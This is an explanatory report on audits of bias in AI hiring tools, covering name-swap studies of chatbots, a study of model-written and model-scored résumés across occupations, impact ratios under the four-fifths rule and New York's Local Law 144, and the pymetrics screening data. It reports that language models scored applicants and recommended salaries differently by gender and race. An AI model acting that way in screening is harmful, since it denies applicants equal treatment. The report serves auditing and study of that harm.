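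The evidence for a trend over time is weaker. Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the "old generation" is a single OpenAI model. Release date is also a poor guide to how a particular model will behave, because models released close together differ. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest racial gap in the audit, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, showed no significant racial gap. Claude 3 Haiku had no significant racial gap either, but favoured women by 5.80 points.

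Differences between models cannot fully explain why the audits disagree, because GPT-3.5 behaved differently in several of them. In Gao and colleagues' audit, it favoured White applicants and men. In An and colleagues' audit, it favoured women but penalised Black men. When Gaebler and colleagues had it rate applications for teaching jobs in Texas, it gave moderately higher ratings to women and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain some of the variation, but the tasks also differed a lot. Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, about a short profile. Gaebler and colleagues supplied a résumé and the transcript of a video interview, and asked for a written summary followed by ratings from 1 to 5.

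Gaebler and colleagues tested whether several features of their task affected the result. They left out the interview, dropped the written summary, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and moved the job from a racially diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia. They also reworded the prompt four times by translating it into another language and back. The pattern persisted each time, so none of these features seems to explain the conflict. The remaining possible explanations are the occupation, the form of the answer, the cues and the applicants, but nobody has varied these one at a time between the two set-ups.

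Gao and colleagues changed only first and last names, while Gaebler and colleagues changed names, titles and pronouns together. Gaebler and colleagues also assigned every applicant one of three similar Texas universities at random, so that the real college would not contradict the new name. The models they tested identified the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time in most cases. A small effect is therefore unlikely to be due to the models missing the cues, but the result reflects all the cues together.

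The task may also explain why Wilson and Caliskan's result differs so much from the others. Their embedding models measure how similar two texts are and don't make hiring decisions, so training that teaches a chatbot to avoid discriminatory decisions may have little influence on them. All three models were built on Mistral 7B, yet Gaebler and colleagues found comparatively small racial disparities in the chat version of Mistral 7B. A company that uses embeddings to find candidates and a chatbot to assess them would need to test both.

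The gap in interview rates depends on the pool of applicants, even when everything else stays the same. Suppose a woman's name lowers every score by one point on a scale of whole numbers, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80. Only women whose files would have scored exactly 80 under a man's name lose an interview because of the name. If 10% of files at one company would score 80 under a man's name and 1% would at another, the same model with the same prompt produces a gap of ten percentage points at the first and one at the second.

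### Opposite effects in different occupations

*Automating Inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, shows how much occupation can matter. Six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, or 60 for each combination of model and occupation. The researchers randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompt and kept the other conditions the same. Models then scored the résumés and recommended salaries. The six models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Meta, and included GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (Antipov, 2026, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*).

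Across all occupations, the average difference between men's and women's scores was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. A general sensitivity to rewording, which a paraphrase baseline would measure, could not easily produce a gap that changes sign with the share of women in the occupation.

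The researchers also simulated a first round of selection. In the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. How serious this gap is depends on the pass rate. If half of the men pass, women are about 90% as likely to pass as men, but if only 10% of the men pass, women are about half as likely.

These effects mostly hurt people who want to enter an occupation dominated by the other gender. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and 100 men and 900 women apply for nursing jobs. If the model favours the majority gender in each occupation, it favours 1,800 of the 2,000 applicants and disadvantages the other 200. An employer who looks only at the typical applicant could miss that the model makes it harder for women to become engineers and for men to become nurses.

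In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues that this cancelling out explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It probably explains part of the disagreement about gender. In the Texas data, for example, two-thirds of the applicants were women and the models favoured women, as one would expect for teaching. But it cannot explain why the models that Gao and colleagues tested differed, since they all judged applicants for the same jobs, and it has no obvious bearing on race.

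When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. The gap reached about $186 in occupations where men's and women's actual pay differs most. When a man's or woman's name replaced the explicit statement, five of the six models still recommended less for women in the occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 recommended more for them.

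### Writing the résumé and judging it

Most hiring audits start with a finished résumé. In this study a model also wrote the résumé, so gender could affect the score through the writing as well. The models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still tell with 81% accuracy whether a model had written the résumé for a man or a woman.

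To separate the two stages, let S(a, b) be the average score of résumés that a model wrote for gender a and that carry the label of gender b. The difference between women's and men's scores is then

S(w, w) - S(m, m) = [S(w, w) - S(m, w)] + [S(m, w) - S(m, m)]

The first bracket is the effect of the writing with the label held at "woman", and the second is the effect of the label on résumés written for men. In an invented example, résumés written for men average 80 with a man's label and 79 with a woman's, and résumés written for women average 78 with a woman's label. Each bracket contributes one point to the total gap of two. An auditor who changed only the label on the men's résumés would find only the one-point effect of the label.

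In the actual study, both stages contributed. Models scored the same document differently when its gender label changed, and the wording they had generated earlier also affected the scores. Keita and colleagues similarly crossed names with descriptions, but they wrote the gendered descriptions themselves, while in this study the models generated them.

The writing effect is probably smaller for people who use a chatbot to improve a real résumé, because the differences in content shrank when the models received detailed information about education and experience. With little information, a model has to invent a career and may rely on stereotypes. The bias in scoring persisted even with the extra detail.

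Instructions were not an effective remedy. Asking for gender neutrality changed little, and telling the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation, several times the original gap. The study used English prompts and American occupations, and as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out, it did not follow any real applicants. The 4.8-point gap therefore comes from a simulated selection, and no one knows how many women have lost interviews this way.

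### The four-fifths rule and name swaps

American regulators usually begin with a different quantity. The impact ratio for a group is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = s_g / s_max

Under the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines issued in 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally a sign of adverse impact. Suppose a screener deletes all names and pronouns, then rejects anyone who has spent more than a year out of work. Of 100 men and 100 women, 10 men and 30 women have such a gap. The selection rates are 90% and 70%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78, just below the threshold.

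Swapping names cannot reveal bias in a screener that never receives them. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method and call it a conservative test, since removing names and pronouns barely changed the gaps between groups of real applicants. A vendor that removes names before the model processes an application can therefore truthfully report a swap effect of zero, even if the tool rejects one group much more often.

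An impact ratio can also pass the four-fifths rule when employers treat applicants unequally. The callback rates in Kline and colleagues' experiment give applicants with Black names a ratio of 0.92, above the 0.8 threshold. But names were assigned at random, so the gap in callbacks shows that some employers treated applicants differently because of their names. The rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's earlier experiment give a ratio of 0.67, so the rule would flag only that result, though both are evidence of unequal treatment. A ratio can also pass because opposing effects offset each other, as several did in *PopResume*.

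Impact ratios are imprecise in small samples. If nine of 10 men and seven of 10 women pass, the ratio is still 0.78, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.89. So auditors usually also test whether the difference in pass rates could be due to chance. In the example with 100 of each, the difference is 3.5 standard errors, well above the usual threshold of 1.96, but with 10 of each it is only 1.1.

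Gaebler and colleagues ran into this problem with 801 applicants. When they counted only the top rating of 5 as a pass, GPT-3.5 passed Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. When they also counted a 4, the difference reversed, and when they also counted a 3, the rates were nearly equal. All the estimates were imprecise. The applicants had not reported their race or gender, so the researchers judged both from the interview videos. The name swap tested a narrower question, but it gave more precise results because each applicant served as their own comparison, and it did not depend on judgments about the real applicants' race.

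Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish the results. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not require the employer to act on a low ratio. Employers also decide whether the law covers them, and Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

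### Four million real applications

The largest study of screening tools in use suggests that such audits can miss a lot. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a program (not a language model) to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people, and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

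Across all positions, the tools recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's researchers had earlier reported the same result. Bommasani and colleagues instead calculated a ratio for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference remained statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

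| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if selected at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Combining positions hides these disparities for the same reason that combining occupations hid the gender effects in *Automating Inequality?*. If a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal. Bommasani and colleagues argue that federal guidelines already call for analyzing each job, and that New York's official instructions seem to let a vendor merge data from many employers. Their recommendation to audit each position separately is convincing, but it requires enough applicants per position. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants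 had reported their race, and about 60% of all applicants had not reported it.

These disparities show that a tool can produce large racial differences in recommendations without access to names, even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. They are not estimates of the causal effect of race. The games display no name that researchers could swap, and the study had no independent measure of how well the applicants would have done the job. Black applicants might have received fewer recommendations for some positions because the games measured habits unrelated to the work, or because the employees used as examples played in a particular way. The data are consistent with either explanation and with a real difference in suitability.

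The study also found that about 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, a harm that no test of a single decision would reveal. If every position had rejected a random 42% of applicants, roughly the average rate, only about one applicant in 6,000 would have been rejected all ten times. Rejection rates vary by position, which changes the true chance baseline somewhat, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found more repeated rejections than chance would produce. One reason is that the company reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. In Kline and colleagues' data, by contrast, rejections by different employers were roughly independent.

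If many employers screen with the same language model, an applicant's name could likewise have the same small effect at each company. Whether this happens is unknown. Bommasani and colleagues describe their study as the first of deployed hiring algorithms across several employers, and they don't expect vendors to share much more data unless the law requires it. They also warn that screening based on games may differ from résumé screening, so their percentages should not be applied to language models.

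Tests of language models also differ greatly from working systems. An employer's system has its own prompt, cut-off and pool of applicants, and recruiters may overrule it. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found large gaps only with more realistic prompts. A published audit of GPT-5.4-mini is therefore a reason to test a product built on that model, but it is a weak basis for predicting what the test will find.

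### Which legal question each measure can answer

Name swaps and impact ratios provide evidence for different legal claims, and neither is enough to settle a disparate-impact case.

| Measure | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name swap on the employer's own system | Did a sign of race or sex change the decision? (disparate treatment) | Disadvantage that comes from other features of the file |
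| Impact ratio for one position | Does the tool select one group much less often? (first step of a disparate-impact claim) | Why the rates differ |
| Impact ratio over many employers | What is the vendor's overall record? (an audit under Local Law 144) | Whether any one position shuts out a group |
| Evidence that scores predict job performance | Can the employer justify the disparity? (business necessity) | Whether a less discriminatory tool would work as well |

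A swap effect in favour of women or Black applicants is also evidence of disparate treatment, because American employment law protects men and White applicants too. The reversal that Gao and colleagues found in newer models would therefore not protect an employer who used one. Gao and colleagues also say that a screener favouring either group fails to treat people equally.

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims since President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. States and cities can also enforce their own laws. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on future employment policy remained unclear.

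Private lawsuits may therefore decide how courts treat these measures. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Tests of public chatbots would be weak evidence in such a case. Workday's own scores for each position would be more useful, together with the results of resubmitting the same applications to its software under different names.
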